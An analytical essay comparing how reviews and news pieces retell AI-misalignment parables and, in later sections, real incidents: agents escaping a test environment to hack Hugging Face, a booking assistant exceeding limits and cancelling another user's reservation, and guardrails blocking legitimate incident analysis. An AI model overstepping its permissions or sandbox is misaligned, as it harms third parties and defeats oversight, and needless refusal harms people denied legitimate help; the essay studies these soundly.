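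Some retellings also include a proposed remedy. Open Culture summarizes Russell's in one sentence, saying that he would program machines with a certain lack of confidence, and adds his remark that machines certain of their objective behave like psychopaths. Koch writes that Russell wants AI to have no objectives of its own and to pursue human interests, especially when it isn't sure what they are. Ma reports that Hinton called for independent evaluators, working for the government, to test AI models.

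Mannie gives the fullest account of any remedy, but it is Bengio's question-answering system without goals, not Russell's uncertain machine. Mannie also reports Bengio's concession that others could ignore his proposal.

Reviewers sometimes mix up Russell's remedy with Bengio's. In the Spectator, Poole describes Russell's solution as giving the machine no goals and building in "epistemic humility", so that it works out what to do by observing what people prefer. Poole admits to simplifying, and is right about the humility, but the machine with no goals is Bengio's idea. Russell's machine has the goal of satisfying human preferences but is uncertain what they are.

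### Means, side effects and malice

People die as a side effect in the ocean story, but in the climate-control and virus stories their deaths are how the AI achieves its goal. Five of the ten retellings blur this difference, usually in the text around the story.

The clearest case is Leslie's review, which describes "a geoengineering robot that asphyxiates humanity to deacidify the oceans" but leaves out the catalyst and the loss of oxygen. Without them, suffocating people sounds like the robot's method of treating seawater. Leslie lists the example with Russell's cancer machine and a household robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child, and in both of those the harm really is the method. Leslie concludes, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here".

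The shortened version makes this verdict look easier to reach than it is. Suffocating people would be an idiotic way to make the sea less acidic, since it does nothing to the water. But finding a reaction that quickly corrects the pH of every ocean would be brilliant chemistry, if it were possible, and people would die because nobody had asked the machine to protect something they needed. Leslie also complains more broadly that Russell reduces intelligence to achieving objectives, and leaving out the catalyst doesn't affect that complaint. Mitchell and Pinker raised similar objections without relying on the ocean story.

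The other four make the opposite mistake and present deliberate killing as an accident. The line below the headline of Wells's article reads "They're not trying to kill us, but they still might accidentally". But the machine in the article concludes that getting rid of people is the easiest way to do its job, so the killing would be deliberate, though not malicious. Ma begins with Hinton's warning that AI could wipe out humanity as a "mere byproduct" of a more innocent task, then describes an AI that concludes the best way to cut carbon dioxide is to get rid of people. Sputnik's report includes the deaths among the "aftereffects" of the machine's strategy, but its next sentence describes killing people as the strategy itself.

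Mannie introduces the virus story with "The Monkey's Paw", saying that you might get your wish "but with other unforeseen consequences". The comparison is better than that explanation, because in both stories the harm is how the wish is granted. The money in Jacobs's tale arrives through the son's death, and Bengio's machine fixes the climate through the virus. But the tale fits only half of what Bengio says in the quotation that follows. It illustrates his point that the instructions weren't clear enough about harm, but not his point that people are the main obstacle to fixing the climate, since the old man in the tale isn't an obstacle to getting the £200.

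The general lesson holds despite these differences, because in every case the machine pursues an objective that leaves out human life. But the differences affect what a reader would think of doing about the danger, since protecting people from an accident is easier than protecting them from a machine when their deaths help it meet its objective.

Making the machine malicious would distort the story much more, because the objective people gave it could then be sound. None of the ten retellings does this. Works in Progress writes that AI systems might misbehave, "not necessarily because of sentience or malice". Both explainers in The Week make much the same point, and Mannie considers apathy towards humans a more reasonable fear than killer robots. The line below Wells's headline also rules out malice, though it gets the accident wrong.

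The pictures published with a story can suggest that the AI is malicious. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), another review of *Human Compatible*, repeats an anecdote from the book. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article on his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots.

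Similar things happened to more careful work. Writers seldom choose their own headlines and pictures, which are all that some readers will see. The podcast edition of *How will AI change the world?*, the TED-Ed animation by Zaidan and Russell, has a blurb with the question of whether we are "doomed to a robotic takeover", although nothing takes over in the ocean story. In the photo caption in Koch's column, Russell warns that AI has ambitions of its own, but the column reports his view that it shouldn't have any. The Week's 2023 explainer says that AI might kill everyone without malice, but it closes with a box on AI in fiction that runs from Frankenstein to Skynet, the defence system in the Terminator films that comes to see humanity as a threat.

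### Other stories in the coverage of the Reith Lectures

Three pieces on Russell's 2021 lectures convey much of the lesson without the ocean or climate examples. Prospect uses Bostrom's paper clips and a smaller example from Iyad Rahwan, who directs a research centre in Berlin on humans and machines. If a company asks a machine to sell more IVF, the machine might encourage people to put off having children so that more of them need IVF later.

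The IVF example is a good substitute for Russell's campaign against childbearing. It also works by persuasion that would be hard to notice, but it doesn't require a machine that rules the world. Rahwan says that a human would have to be very villainous to think of it, whereas the people who built the machine wouldn't even know. It can't illustrate the end of humanity, since an IVF company needs customers. Prospect then explains all three of Russell's principles by imagining a machine that keeps asking questions such as "Do you want me to stop yet?"

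The Day's *The most profound change in human history*, a news article for schools, invents a machine whose task is to make money on the stock market. The machine buys shares in arms companies and starts a world war. The story has all four parts and is easy to follow, but the only remedy it offers is the word "safeguards". The article also says such a machine is dangerous because, unlike a human, it isn't limited by moral considerations. Pupils could conclude that the machine's character was at fault, when the story is about somebody who asked only for money.

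The summary on the socialist website has no story. It says that people give machines objectives and let them find the method, and that a machine won't know if the objectives are ill-considered. It reports the three principles in some detail, including the requirement that a machine must always let people switch it off in case it is the problem. It also includes Russell's view of corporations as profit-maximising algorithms, and his remark that it is silly to blame them because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". It is the shortest of the three pieces and probably the least memorable, but it is more accurate than The Day about fixed objectives.

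### Real incidents in place of invented ones

Climate and ocean stories have become scarce in recent coverage. Of six pieces from December 2025 onwards, only Ma's describes people asking a machine to fix the climate, and none mentions ocean acidification. Koch uses King Midas and the cancer story, while Russell's interview in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* includes the story of the machine that freezes everyone. The other three are Gardels' *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and an explainer by Liming Zhu for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

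One reason is that writers now have real events to describe. Gardels opens with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) uses the same attack to explain what researchers mean by the alignment problem. But writers still use the older tales. CSIRO's explainer begins with Midas and "The Monkey's Paw" before discussing the attack, and the extract from Walsh's book (2026) in *AI's 'King Midas' problem* uses Midas to represent the whole problem.

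The attack fits the four parts of the invented stories well. OpenAI asked its agents to solve some cybersecurity test problems. According to CSIRO, they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that another company might have the solutions, and attacked its systems. The request was harmless, but the agents carried it out through a crime against a company that had nothing to do with the test. Zhu calls this specification gaming, in which a system achieves the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task.

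In Zhu's other, more everyday example, an Australian asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant discovered that the booking software didn't enforce its limits on how far ahead customers could book, so it booked beyond them. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation. This resembles the climate-control story on a much smaller scale, because another person was in the way of the machine's goal, the machine had not been instructed to consider that person, and removing them was easy.

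CSIRO's explainer also keeps the argument about prohibitions that most climate retellings leave out. Zhu writes that rules such as not hacking third parties or not cancelling other people's bookings may help, but people can't predict every route a capable agent might find. Zhu adds two difficulties that Russell's fish and seaweed don't illustrate. A machine may fail to see that a rule applies, as when an Anthropic model noticed signs that it was on the open internet but decided this could still be part of the exercise. A rule may also apply too widely. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker.

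Real incidents are useful because they are evidence. Nobody can object that the gym assistant's plan was chemically impossible, or that a clever machine would never do such a thing. But the harm in these incidents is far smaller than the loss of the atmosphere. The gym case involved only a lost place, and even the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so a writer who wants to show that misspecified objectives could end humanity still has to argue from the small case to the large one.

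Writers are also more inclined to give the machine a motive when the events are real. Gardels writes that OpenAI's model "went rogue by its own reasoning". In The Star, Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit on the risks from superintelligence, says the agents committed crimes "on their own initiative" and calls the attack "GPT's first felony". Axios describes recent AI agents as having acted "maliciously". But the agents had a task, and according to CSIRO they attacked the company because it might have the answers. Zhu says they did not "want power" and gained access and resources only as a means of solving the test.

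Part of the explanation may be that the invented stories gave readers a reason for the machine's behaviour. Axios lists what a rogue AI might do, including copying itself, resisting shutdown and developing biological weapons, but apart from mentioning misaligned goals it doesn't explain why a machine would do these things. The catalyst story shows how a machine could kill everyone while cleaning the sea, but someone who has read only the list of attacks will probably assume that the machine is hostile.

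CSIRO's explainer ends with a criticism of the whole genre. Zhu argues that the old tales gave people only one chance to get a wish right, whereas people can inspect an AI's plan before it acts. Another AI, similar to Bengio's Scientist AI, would ask the genie how it meant to grant the wish, and a person or a third AI would check the answer. Predicting every surprising strategy is hard, but anyone can see what is wrong with a plan that includes "cancel somebody else's booking".

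That would work well against the climate-control machine if it described its plan honestly, because getting rid of people would be one of the steps. It would work less well for the oceans, where suffocating people would be a side effect of the plan, so the reviewers or the supervising AI would have to predict what the catalyst would do to the air.
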